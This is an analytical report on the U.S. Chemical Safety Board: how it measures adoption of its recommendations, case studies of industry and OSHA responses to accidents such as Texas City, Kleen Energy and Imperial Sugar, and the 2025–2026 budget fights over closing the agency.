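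The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) found that the CSB did no follow-up after closing a recommendation. The board completed its first follow-up survey in fiscal year 2010, and for a time its rules required one every five years. The June 2024 version of Board Order 022 requires an annual audit of data quality but no longer includes the five-year survey. Without that survey, the board might not notice if a company dropped a safety program years after the board had counted it as a success.

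### How long adoption takes

The board expects recipients to carry out a recommendation within three to five years, or within six months if the board has marked it as urgent. If a recipient misses the five-year limit without good reason, staff propose closing the recommendation as unacceptable.

The closures of January 20, 2026 illustrate the usual delay. Two of the nine recommendations went to the St. Louis Board of Aldermen after an explosion at the Loy-Lange Box Company there in April 2017. A badly corroded pressure vessel exploded and flew into a neighboring building, killing one worker and three members of the public. The closures came almost nine years later, and the CSB was responsible for most of that time because it did not publish its report until July 2022.

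| Accident | Recipient | Years from accident to report | Years from report to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy-Lange, St. Louis, 2017 | City aldermen | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Kuraray, Texas, 2018 | Company | More than 4 | 3.1 |
| Intercontinental Terminals, Texas, 2019 | Company | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Bio-Lab, Louisiana, 2020 | Company | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LyondellBasell, Texas, 2021 | Company and a trade association | About 2 | 2.7 |

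In the first three cases, the recipients carried out the recommendations to the board's satisfaction in less time than the board had taken to issue them. These reports were part of the backlog, and the agency has since become much faster. The four reports it published in fiscal year 2025 came out 365 to 465 days after the first site visit.

The ninth closure in that round was much older. It concerned a recommendation to the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, which also writes many of its technical standards. The board had made it after investigating a 2007 propane fire at a Valero refinery in Texas. Other recommendations have taken even longer:

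- In April 2024 the board closed a recommendation to API from its investigation of a 2001 sulfuric acid tank explosion, according to the CSB's *Board Votes* page.
- In June 2025 it closed recommendations to API and federal offshore regulators that followed the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.
- In March 2026 it closed one to California's governor and legislature, more than 11 years after its final report on a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond.

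The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page shows an even wider range. In a May 2026 report on an explosion at a food coloring plant in Kentucky, the board asked a molasses company to add to its safety data sheets the temperature at which its invert sugar decomposes and the consequences of exceeding it. The board had closed that recommendation by the fall. The International Code Council, which publishes the model fire code, still has open recommendations from reports of March 2003 and May 2008. The board rates both responses as acceptable because the council plans to act, but that is a generous rating for a recommendation that has been open for 23 years.

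Persistent follow-up can work. Chemical Processing's *CSB Is Like a Dog with a Bone Investigating Safety Cases* (2024), a trade magazine's account of a public meeting, reports that the staff who follow up on old recommendations closed the last open ones from six investigations in fiscal year 2024, including one into a 2001 accident.

These dates show only roughly when anything became safer. Staff have up to 270 days to evaluate a recipient's documents, and then the board has to vote, so a company may have fixed its plant long before the recommendation is closed. But an average that includes only closed recommendations understates the delay, because it leaves out those still open, which tend to be the slowest. A better measure would be the share of each year's recommendations that recipients had adopted after one, three and five years.

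### Comparing the board with the NTSB

The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations on transport companies or regulators either, so its acceptance rate is the obvious comparison. But an "acceptance rate" can mean several things, as the CSB's own numbers from January 2017 demonstrate:

| Adopted recommendations as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations issued | 523 ÷ 788 | 66% |
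| All recommendations closed | 523 ÷ 599 | 87% |
| Those closed as either adopted or unacceptable | 523 ÷ 546 | 96% |

All three rates are defensible. The lowest includes recommendations that nobody has had time to carry out, and the highest leaves out every case that the board withdrew or that events overtook. An agency could move from 66 to 96 percent by changing the denominator, without anyone following more of its recommendations. An NTSB acceptance rate is not comparable with the CSB's 88 percent, because its numerator counts only successes, while the CSB's counts every closure. A fair comparison would also use the same denominator for both agencies.

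The NTSB and the CSB use similar basic categories for responses to their recommendations. In definitions published in 2008, the NTSB used "acceptable action" for completed work that complied with the recommendation, and had a separate status for recipients who did more. The agencies' workloads differ more, with the NTSB issuing 131 recommendations in 2025 and the CSB issuing 25 in fiscal year 2025. The recipients also differ, since much of the NTSB's advice goes to a few federal transport agencies that already regulate the industries concerned.

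The NTSB is also more open than the CSB about its failures in one respect. An appendix to its annual report to Congress lists the recommendations to the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable that year. The CSB's equivalent report presents 902 closures as successes, but at least 76 of those recommendations were not adopted, unless the board has upgraded some since it counted them in 2017.

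### Who decides what counts as a success

The CSB decides whether its own recommendations have been followed, and nobody outside the agency has to agree. Its staff propose a status for each recommendation, its members vote, and the agency cites the total in its performance reports and budget requests. The agency publishes a short summary of each change in status, which lets outsiders check individual decisions, but it keeps the staff's full evaluation confidential.

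In January 2017, only eight of the 523 adopted recommendations were "acceptable alternatives." In the five rounds of closures that Coyle covered in 2025 and 2026, 14 of 26 were. The board may have become more flexible about how recipients solve a problem, which would be sensible. It may also have become more willing to settle for less so that it could close old cases, or these rounds may be unusual. The counts don't show which explanation is right, so somebody would have to read what each recipient did.

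The adoption rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Adding a decomposition temperature to a data sheet counts as one success, and so would a national rule on combustible dust that covered thousands of workplaces. Suppose the board makes ten recommendations after an accident, nine asking a company to rewrite its procedures and one asking OSHA for a new rule. If the company agrees and OSHA refuses, the adoption rate is 90 percent, but plants elsewhere are no safer. A board could therefore raise its rate by recommending only small changes that are easy to accept. The CSB prefers changes with national reach, which are harder to win, so its rate is probably lower than it would be if the board tried only to maximize it.

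Adoption also doesn't prove that the board caused the change. A company that has just lost two workers and a building has plenty of other reasons to act, including lawsuits, OSHA fines, and pressure from insurers and employees. It might have installed the same alarm without any recommendation. A trade association asked to rewrite a standard because of an accident at one member's plant is less likely to have acted anyway, since it was under much less pressure. Even then, other people may have been asking for the same change. To measure the board's influence, a researcher would need to know what similar organizations did after accidents the board did not investigate. The researcher could start with the many reported accidents that the CSB never investigates.

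### Do accidents become less common?

The CSB's figures do not measure whether its recommendations prevent accidents. The agency's staff wrote in their 2022 follow-up report that their survey was not designed to determine the impact of recommendations. That would have required reliable accident figures from before and after each change, which the agency's list of accidents from news stories could not provide. The NTSB has the same difficulty. In 2008 it said it did no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations, and its current chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, writes that its full impact is hard to quantify because its successes are things that did not happen.

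In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, the CSB argued that preventing even one catastrophe would more than repay its costs. A 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery caused an estimated $750 million in losses, enough to fund the agency for about 52 years at $14.4 million a year. The board therefore doesn't need to prevent many accidents to be worth the money, but this comparison is not evidence that it has prevented any.

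Better data would help, and the 2020 reporting rule has started to provide them. Companies reported 120 accidents in fiscal year 2025, but these are spread over many hazards, and most recommendations address only one. If a hazard causes an average of two accidents a year and a new standard has no effect on it, the expected number over the next five years is ten. There is still about a 7 percent chance of five or fewer, which would make it look as if the standard had cut the risk by at least half.

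The timing of recommendations makes their effect harder to measure. The board usually makes them after a serious accident, and sometimes after several similar ones. If those accidents came close together partly by chance, there would probably be fewer afterward whatever anyone did, and comparing the years before and after a recommendation would wrongly credit the board with that drop. Comparing states or cities that adopted a recommended rule with others that did not would be more convincing, but the places that adopt safety rules may differ from the rest in other ways, and few of them have enough serious accidents to compare.

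## When do recipients act on advice they are free to ignore?

Adoption rates show how often recipients follow the CSB's recommendations, but not why. The explosion at the Kleen Energy power plant in Middletown, Connecticut, is a useful case because the board sent similar urgent requests to several recipients at once, and they responded very differently.

On February 7, 2010, workers at the unfinished plant were cleaning its new fuel pipes with a "gas blow," which forces natural gas through a pipe at high pressure to push out debris. The gas came out of open pipes near the ground, in a congested area beside the main building, and exploded. The explosion killed six workers and injured at least 50 others. Compressed air or nitrogen would also have cleaned the pipes, and the CSB considered both affordable.

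Less than five months later, the board voted 4–1 to issue 18 urgent recommendations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Wants OSHA, NFPA to Act on Gas Purging* (2010). Four of the recipients responded as follows.

| Recipient | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) | Ban gas blows in its fuel gas code | Wrote a new standard banning them, in under 24 weeks |
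| State of Connecticut | Ban gas blows at power plants by law | Passed a ban in July 2011 |
| American Society of Mechanical Engineers | Require safer cleaning methods in its power piping code | Added a reference to NFPA's standard in 2018 |
| OSHA | Write a national rule on fuel gas | Declined |

NFPA is a private nonprofit that writes fire codes. Its existing fuel gas code exempted power plants, and NFPA told the CSB that amending it would take too long and would not do enough about hazards outside the utilities sector. NFPA instead wrote a separate standard, NFPA 56, through a fast procedure it had never used before. It normally takes about 104 weeks to develop a code, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* for this request. The CSB rated the result as exceeding what it had asked for.

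Connecticut's law also came quickly, but the CSB was not the only body asking for it. The law's title refers to the Thomas Commission's recommendations. Moure-Eraso (2011), then the CSB's chair, wrote to thank the governor and said he hoped for a permanent ban.

The mechanical engineers did much less. They added a sentence to their code advising users that cleaning flammable gas systems "may be subject to the requirements of" NFPA 56, and the CSB accepted this as enough in its 2020 summary.

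OSHA first told the board it would consider a rule, then said it preferred to see how well NFPA's standards worked. In April 2021 it confirmed that it did not intend to write a rule. Three months later, 11 years after marking the recommendation urgent, the board closed it and rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

### How an optional standard gains force

NFPA's standard still had some legal effect after OSHA's refusal. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, even where OSHA has no specific rule. To enforce this "general duty clause", OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard and that a practical remedy existed. A published standard helps show both. OSHA told the board that it would use NFPA 56 and its own warning letter to support citations under the clause, according to the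 CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) on the fuel gas rule. This is weaker than a rule, because OSHA has to make the argument again in each case, but a company that ignores NFPA 56 still takes a legal risk.

Industry standards can also fill in the details of a general rule. OSHA's process safety management standard requires plants to assess the hazards of where they put buildings, and EHS Today reports that oil and chemical companies widely use a guide from the American Petroleum Institute (API) to do it. When API changes the guide, many companies change how they comply with OSHA's rule.

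In other cases, a state or city adopts a private code as law. In 2011, three accidents at the Hoeganaes iron powder plant in Gallatin, Tennessee, killed five workers. Tennessee and Gallatin had both adopted the International Fire Code, which listed NFPA's standards on explosive dust but did not make clear whether companies had to follow them. The CSB asked the code's publisher to clarify this. The 2018 edition states that the listed standards "shall be complied with" and requires existing plants to carry out a dust hazard analysis, according to the CSB's *The Importance of Industry Safety Guidelines, Codes, and Standards*. The new wording is binding wherever a government adopts that edition.

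Courts and insurers may add to the pressure. The CSB's statute keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but courts commonly let juries hear about industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Insurers publish safety guidance and can charge more, or refuse cover, when a plant falls short. In one recommendation to a milling company, the CSB cited guidance from FM Global, a large property insurer. But in its accounts of the cases in this section, the board does not credit any change to an insurer or a lawsuit, so it's hard to say how much either matters.

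All of this depends on what the standard requires. After a 2012 refinery fire, the CSB asked API to "require" companies to identify and inspect certain pipes that corrode quickly. API covered every point but wrote that companies "should" do so. The board accepted this wording as an alternative, and CSB staff explained at a public meeting that API's recommended practices generally don't contain requirements.

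### Trailers and tired workers

After the 2005 Texas City explosion, the CSB issued 26 recommendations to nine recipients. By March 2025 it had closed 25 of them as successes, according to its report *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The report is openly advocacy, but its dates and details let readers trace individual recommendations.

API's guide let each company set its own criteria for trailers like those where the Texas City victims died, and BP had decided that trailers used for short periods posed little or no danger. On October 25, 2005, seven months after the explosion and well before finishing its investigation, the CSB urgently asked API to revise the guide. A group of refiners, unions and consultants took on the work, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *API develops recommended practices for refineries*.

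After API produced a draft in December 2006, the CSB's director of recommendations, Manuel Gomez, complained that it fell short on several points, including minimum safe distances, EHS Today reported. API published the final version, Recommended Practice 753, in June 2007. It bans light wooden trailers from a zone near process equipment and limits who may work in portable buildings there. The CSB closed the request in March 2008.

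Publishing a standard doesn't guarantee that companies will move their trailers. The CSB's evidence that companies changed comes from Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, which exploded in 2018. Since 2013, the refinery had required contractors to use blast-resistant trailers during major maintenance, as the CSB had recommended to the industry. It had also moved contractor trailers out of the refinery in the early 2000s, possibly before the CSB had asked anyone to. Husky's experience is encouraging, but a survey of where refineries put their trailers before and after 2007 would be much better evidence.

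The recommendation on fatigue took far longer to resolve. In March 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard limiting hours and consecutive days of work. API issued one in April 2010, the first for the petroleum industry. The CSB's staff released a critique of it (2013) for public comment, and API later invited them to meetings of the committee that was revising it. The second edition changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made it harder for companies to approve the riskiest exceptions. The board closed the recommendation in January 2021, almost 14 years after making it, according to the CSB's summary of that decision.

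The CSB asked for the union to be involved. Staff said that naming the union in the request let the board influence who took part, which matters because participation in such committees is voluntary. Union representatives attended the meetings on the second edition. The CSB does not say which of the changes they argued for, so the representatives' effect on the text is unclear.

The one Texas City recommendation still open in March 2025 was to OSHA. BP had never formally reviewed how its budget and staff cuts would affect safety. The CSB therefore wanted the PSM standard to require a safety review before mergers, staff cuts and similar changes, as it already did before changes to equipment. OSHA answered that the standard already covered such changes and sent its regional offices a memo saying so. The CSB's *Staff Evaluation Summaries* (2013) object that a memo is not a permanent change to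 the rule. They also cite a 2002 survey in which only 44 percent of chemical companies assessed organizational changes, so most of the industry apparently did not read the standard as OSHA did.

### California's refinery rules

California did adopt a requirement of this kind, along with many others. It could do so because it runs its own workplace safety program, Cal/OSHA, with its own process safety rules.

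On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, releasing a vapor cloud that engulfed 19 employees. They narrowly escaped before it caught fire. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. Governor Jerry Brown started a refinery safety initiative, and by February 2014 its working group had taken up many of the CSB's recommendations, according to ISHN's *California moves ahead on refinery safety improvements* (2014).

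The state's new refinery rule took effect on October 1, 2017. Companies must now look systematically for ways pipes and vessels could deteriorate, and consider the most effective safeguards first. They must also review organizational changes and study how staffing, fatigue and shift work affect safety. After any event that caused a major incident, or reasonably could have, they must look for root causes.

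The rule left out several things the CSB wanted. Cal/OSHA doesn't have to review each refinery's hazard analysis or carry out preventive inspections, and refineries don't have to publish a summary of the analysis. According to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the CSB accepted the rule as an alternative partly because Cal/OSHA can ask for an analysis and already has the power to inspect.

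That was generous, because Cal/OSHA needed inspectors to use its power to inspect, and the CSB's own investigation had found that it lacked the money for thorough inspections. In 2020 and most of 2021, its refinery staff were helping other offices with COVID-related inspections and did none of the audits that check refineries' safety programs, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022).

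Those audits delayed a related recommendation, made in November 2014, that California collect and publish warning signs such as overdue inspections. Refineries now submit a public form every year by June 30, and Cal/OSHA has added the subject to its audits. Messer recorded that the board closed the recommendation on March 16, 2026. According to Coyle, the board also closed another recommendation from the Chevron investigation that day, addressed to API, and one addressed to the milling company Didion.

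### The company that had the accident

Companies that have just had an accident seem to have the strongest reasons to cooperate, and BP cooperated. It received 12 of the Texas City recommendations, and the board had closed all 12 as successes by 2025. BP commissioned the independent Baker panel, appointed directors to oversee process safety and began to track measures such as leaks and overdue inspections. An industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, later wrote that the panel's warning about weaknesses beyond BP had prompted many other companies to improve their safety culture. If so, a recommendation to BP also influenced companies that had not received it.

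Chevron's record shows why it can be hard to tell whether a company acted on advice or because it had to. The CSB urgently asked Chevron to report safety indicators from its California refineries to regulators. The board closed that request in January 2021, after state rules had made the reporting compulsory. Chevron also agreed to replace piping at Richmond under a settlement with Cal/OSHA, according to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA, Chevron reach settlement in 2012 Richmond refinery fire* (2017). The CSB had influenced the state's rules, but the regulator had the power over the company.

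Didion Milling, a Wisconsin company, was less cooperative. After a fatal dust explosion there in 2017, the CSB made nine recommendations to the company, including a new dust safety program and better protective clothing. In December 2025 the CSB still listed all nine as open, with an unacceptable response or none, and the first closure came in March 2026. The CSB didn't publish its report until December 2023, when the urgency had probably faded. One recommendation concerned the design of the "reconstructed facility," and a design is much cheaper to change before a company rebuilds than afterward.

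### The dust rule that OSHA never wrote

Many ordinary materials, including sugar, flour and metal powder, can explode when their dust hangs in the air near a flame or spark. In 2003, three dust explosions in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana killed 14 workers. The CSB studied the problem nationally and, in November 2006, asked OSHA for a standard covering general industry. *Combustible Dust Hazard Investigation* lists the provisions the CSB wanted, including hazard assessments, housekeeping, building design and training.

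OSHA resisted a new rule at first, but it did other things the board had asked for. In October 2007 it began an enforcement program aimed at dusty workplaces, using its existing rules.

On February 7, 2008, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar plant in Port Wentworth, Georgia. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt under its sugar silos, which let dust build up inside. The first explosion spread through the plant and set off others, killing 14 workers and injuring 36. The next month, OSHA sent a bulletin about dust to some 30,000 workplaces. In April 2009, it announced that it would write a rule after all. The CSB urged it in September to "proceed expeditiously."

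The work went slowly from there:

- **October 2009:** OSHA asked for public comment and then held meetings with interested groups. It twice postponed the next step, a review by a panel of small businesses.
- **December 2011:** After the deaths at Hoeganaes, the CSB asked OSHA to propose a rule within a year. In January 2012 OSHA published an agenda that gave the date of the next step as "undetermined."
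- **July 2013:** The board called OSHA's responses to seven recommendations unacceptable, four of them on dust. It also made the dust rule the first of its "Most Wanted" safety improvements, according to CSB (2013).
- **2013 to 2016:** OSHA moved the small business panel from November 2013 to December 2014, and then to February, August and finally October 2016.
- **March 2017:** OSHA withdrew the proposal, as CSB's *OSHA's Combustible Dust Rulemaking* records.

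OSHA cited "resource constraints and other priorities" for dropping the dust rule. The National Law Review reported that OSHA removed sixteen items from its agenda at that time, including rules on infectious disease and on violence in healthcare, and gave the same explanation for those it had withdrawn. The timing fitted the new Trump administration's aim of reducing regulation. So the reason had nothing to do with whether a dust rule would work. But the rule was not nearly ready, since OSHA had still not published a proposal after eight years.

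Private organizations acted much faster after the Imperial Sugar explosion. AIB International, which inspects and trains food companies, and the American Bakers Association produced the training and auditing material the board had requested. By the fourth anniversary, the dust rule was the only recommendation not yet carried out, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard*.

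In November 2023 the board replaced the 2006 and 2009 requests with one from the Didion investigation that it considered more comprehensive. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists the older request as "Closed – Reconsidered/Superseded," so it counts toward the share of recommendations closed even though OSHA never issued the rule. In December 2025 the CSB still listed every recommendation from the Didion investigation as open, including the new request to OSHA.

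### Chemicals that are dangerous in combination

The CSB also asked for a rule on reactive chemicals in 2002 and has not got that one either. Some chemical reactions give off heat faster than a plant can remove it, which can burst a vessel. The board counted 167 serious incidents involving reactive chemicals between 1980 and 2001, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people. OSHA's PSM standard covered only about half of the incidents because it lists individual chemicals that are highly reactive by themselves, so a plant could mix two unlisted chemicals that react dangerously together without coming under the rule.

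In September 2002 the board voted 5–0 for 18 recommendations, after hearing from three workers severely burned in a reactive accident in Texas. It asked OSHA to extend the PSM standard, and EPA its own accident rules, to reactive hazards. OSHA's head, John Henshaw, preferred to publish guidance and use the general duty clause, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*. In November 2003 OSHA formally answered that it had not decided, because there was no consensus on the best approach. The board voted unanimously in February 2004 to call this answer unacceptable, according to the blog post *Chem Board Found To Be One of Few Government Agencies Not Comatose* (2004).

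OSHA faced a technical problem. An inspector can easily check a plant's chemicals against a list, but many chemicals become dangerous only when combined with certain others, at certain temperatures or in certain quantities, so a rule has to specify which combinations it covers. That difficulty justified a few years' delay, but it doesn't explain why the question was still unresolved two decades later.

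OSHA eventually carried out a smaller request from the same study, to collect data on reactive incidents. The CSB closed that request as a success in October 2021, and its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* describes OSHA as still evaluating how the PSM standard should treat reactive hazards. After investigating a December 2020 dryer explosion that killed a worker at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia, the CSB repeated its request for changes to the standard, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board calls for changes to OSHA’s PSM standard*. In a video about the accident, board member Sylvia Johnson said that neither OSHA nor EPA had acted.

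Industry groups did more. The Center for Chemical Process Safety published guidance on managing reactive hazards that went beyond the board's request. Two trade associations, one for chemical manufacturers and one for distributors, changed their members' safety programs in ways that satisfied the board.

### Valves that nobody can reach

In July 2024 the CSB made three recommendations about remote isolation, which means closing a valve automatically or from a safe distance. In 2019, fires at a storage terminal and a chemical plant in Texas and at a refinery in Philadelphia grew much worse because workers could not safely stop the flow of chemicals. The fires at the chemical plant, in Port Neches, burned for more than a month, and the accident caused about $600 million in damage on and off the site.

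The board had evidence that optional guidance on remote isolation was not enough. Such guidance had existed for years, but the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2024) for OSHA explains that companies had not followed it consistently. The board asked API to use mandatory wording, EPA to make plants assess whether they need the equipment, and OSHA to update the PSM standard. Catherine Sandoval, then a board member, said the technology already existed and the problem was getting companies to use it, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board pushes for expanded use of remote isolation equipment*.

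The 180 days that the law allows for a formal answer ended in January 2025. Both requests to regulators were still open in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). Neither agency has necessarily refused, but EPA seems unlikely to issue a new requirement soon, since by summer 2026 it was moving to roll back other accident rules that it considered too burdensome.

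The board released a video about the three accidents on November 12, 2026. The CSB can use its videos to reach plant managers and engineers directly, without the agreement of a regulator or trade association. A manager who watches one might order new valves the next week, though the board has no good way of knowing how often that happens. Publicity aimed at regulators has a poor record in these cases. The board listed the dust rule as its "Most Wanted" improvement for more than three years, and then OSHA dropped the rule.

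### The midair collision near Washington

The better-known National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can have similar trouble. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airplanes, and found that the FAA had failed to act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations of its own.

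Almost everyone in Congress wanted to respond, but the two chambers passed different bills. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would have carried out an old NTSB recommendation on ADS-B In, equipment that lets a pilot see the positions of other aircraft. In the House, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under fast-track rules. The House passed its own, broader bill in April 2026 by 396 to 10. *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said the revised text of that bill would address the board's recommendations once agencies had completed the required actions.

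In late July the two chambers were still negotiating, and the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly urged them to finish (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer its direction. Eighteen months after the crash, the obstacle was that two groups of legislators each had their own plan and neither could act alone, no longer a lack of evidence or support.

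### What the successes have in common

The fairest comparison is between recipients who heard about the same accidents, because they were reacting to the same deaths and the same evidence.

| Accident or study | What industry groups or states did | What OSHA did |
|---|---|---|
| Tank explosion at the Motiva refinery, 2001 | API revised its tank inspection standards | Promised in 2003 to clarify its instructions to inspectors, but had not done so ten years later |
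| Reactive chemicals study, 2002 | Industry groups published guidance and changed their safety programs | Collected data, but did not extend the PSM standard |
| Texas City, 2005 | API wrote standards on trailers and fatigue | Sent a memo, but did not amend the PSM standard |
| Imperial Sugar, 2008 | Two baking organizations produced training and auditing material | Began a dust rule, then withdrew it |
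| Kleen Energy, 2010 | NFPA wrote a standard and Connecticut passed a law | Warned employers, but declined to write a rule |

In all five cases, other recipients did roughly what the board wanted, while OSHA did less than it asked. Reluctance may not be the only reason, because the board usually asked OSHA for a binding rule and private groups for guidance, and a rule is far harder to produce. OSHA has to consult small businesses, take public comment and keep the project alive through changes of administration, while NFPA only had to follow its own procedures.

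California and Connecticut both adopted binding rules, which helps to separate the effect of who receives a recommendation from the effect of what it asks for. California's rule covered only refineries, and Connecticut's covered only pipe cleaning at power plants. The dust rule would have applied to food, metal and many other industries across the country, so far more companies had a reason to object. But both states had just had a frightening accident, so it is impossible to say whether the rules' narrow scope or local pressure mattered more.

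Cost also seems to matter. Companies could replace gas blows with air and park trailers farther away without redesigning a plant, while fitting remote valves throughout an old refinery is likely to be expensive. The recipient of the advice often faces a different cost from the companies that have to change. API can publish a sentence containing "should" for almost nothing, which may be why it agrees to do so, but each refinery still decides whether to spend the money.

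The evidence on timing is mixed. NFPA and API both acted within two years on urgent requests that the board had made within seven months of the accident. But OSHA turned down its Kleen Energy request, which it received on the same day as NFPA. OSHA also announced its dust rule 14 months after the deaths at Imperial Sugar, then made little progress on it. The fatigue standard, in contrast, succeeded after almost 14 years. Prompt requests probably help when the recipient can act quickly, but they don't give it authority or money it lacks.

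A dozen or so cases can't show how much each of these features matters. They come from more than 1,000 recommendations and aren't typical, because the CSB publicizes its successes and campaigns about its worst failures, so routine cases get little attention. The favorable features also tend to occur together, since a narrow request is usually cheaper and quicker to carry out. The cases also make regulatory recommendations look less likely to be adopted than they are. Recipients adopted more than half of those in the CSB's 2022 follow-up report.

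## Can such a body survive its budget fights and empty seats?

The CSB needs Congress to fund it every year, the president to nominate its members and the Senate to confirm them. If any of them does nothing, the board can stop working even though the law that created it is still in force. This happened before the agency opened, when it went seven years without a budget. The Trump administration now wants to close it, arguing that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. The Clinton administration gave the same reason for not funding it.

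### Six requests for no money

In every year of his first term, President Trump asked Congress to stop funding the board, but Congress held the board's budget steady or raised it. He asked again on May 30, 2025, in his budget proposal for fiscal year 2026. Joselow reports in *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency* that the plan would permanently cancel the board's funding by September 30, 2026.

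The House bill cut the board's funding by 43 percent, to $8.2 million, while the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26–2 for a bill that kept the full $14.4 million (Safety+Health, *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*). Congress settled on $14 million in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, and Trump signed the bill on January 23. The final bill passed 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, but the votes are weak evidence of support for the CSB because the same bill funded EPA and several whole departments, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026).

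In April 2026 the president requested no funding for the CSB for the sixth time. The CSB's request to Congress for fiscal year 2027 gives only one reason, a plan to "streamline functions across government." The House again started at about $8.2 million and raised the figure to $14 million in June. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Result |
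|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0 | $8.2 million | $14.4 million | $14 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $8.2 million, then $14 million | Bill released in November | Temporary funding through December 11, 2026 |

The temporary money comes from a stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The law generally keeps agencies at their 2026 funding level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). In early December 2026, the board has about a week of guaranteed funding left. It will probably get more, because both chambers have always rejected closing it, but it can't be sure of a full year's budget when it hires an investigator or begins a long case.

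Inflation has also reduced what the board can do. Its budget was $14.4 million in 2023 and has not grown since. If prices have risen by 3 percent a year, the $14 million for 2026 buys about 11 percent less than the 2023 budget did.

### The case for closing it

After the Longview accident, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told the Oregon broadcaster OPB that the board was redundant because its authorities properly belong to EPA and OSHA. It also called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's right to oversee the executive branch (Dake, 2026, *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*).

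The CSB made another argument for its own closure in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. It dismissed its work as "unprompted studies of the chemical industry," objected that it had no authority to create or enforce the policies it recommended, and said the work should move to agencies that can issue regulations. Jordan Barab, a deputy head of OSHA under President Obama, paraphrased the request as "We don't deserve to live; please kill us." He inferred that the White House had imposed the wording, and he was probably right, since the board's chair, Steve Owens, released a video defending the agency the following month. The board has the legal right to send Congress its budget requests without anyone's approval, but that right is of little use if its leaders can't or won't exercise it.

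The duplication argument is partly correct. After a serious accident, the CSB, EPA and OSHA may all interview the same workers and demand the same records. But EPA and OSHA look mainly for violations, as John Bresland, a former CSB chair, argued in reply. The CSB can also examine the regulators themselves. For example, OSHA could have investigated its own thin record of inspections at Texas City, but it would have had good reasons not to publicize the result. AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025), an article from an association of workplace health specialists, points out that Congress separated the jobs for this reason.

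The complaint about authority is weaker. The statute requires the board to investigate serious releases and lets it study hazards, so the studies were not "unprompted". Moving the investigators into OSHA would put them closer to the people who write rules, which might help a little. But OSHA already had the authority to write rules on combustible dust and reactive chemicals, as well as evidence from the CSB, and it wrote neither.

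The constitutional argument is about who may fire the board's members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court refused to immediately reinstate two independent regulators whom Trump had fired, and indicated that a president may have the power to remove such officials. Even if the administration is right, that isn't a reason to close the board. Its members could still investigate accidents, though they would find it harder to criticize the agencies of a president who could fire them.

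The board's defenders in Congress included members of both parties. A group of House members wrote to Trump in June 2025 urging him to reverse his decision, and Senator Patty Murray, a senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, took credit for stopping the closure that year. Unions had campaigned for the board's first budget in the 1990s. After a chemical leak killed two people at a West Virginia plant, worker advocates warned that closing the board could leave states with a history of such accidents more vulnerable, Mountain State Spotlight reported.

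### Why companies defended their investigator

The chemical industry also wanted to keep the board. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade group for US chemical manufacturers, said it valued the CSB's work and would tell the White House and Congress so. The Chlorine Institute, which represents companies that make and distribute chlorine, said it was "deeply concerned." IHMM, a professional body for people who manage hazardous materials, lobbied both chambers for the $14 million (*Chemical Safety Board Funding*).

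Companies benefit because the board gives them information that their competitors would otherwise keep private. Edward Speyer, a chemical engineer at a technical foam maker, said in Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* that, in his experience, most companies keep accidents in-house as much as they can. He said the CSB had given him dozens of detailed reports from other plants, some about technology that his employer did not yet use. Every company would like to read about its competitors' accidents but has little reason to publish its own. An investigator that can compel evidence and publish the results solves this problem for all of them.

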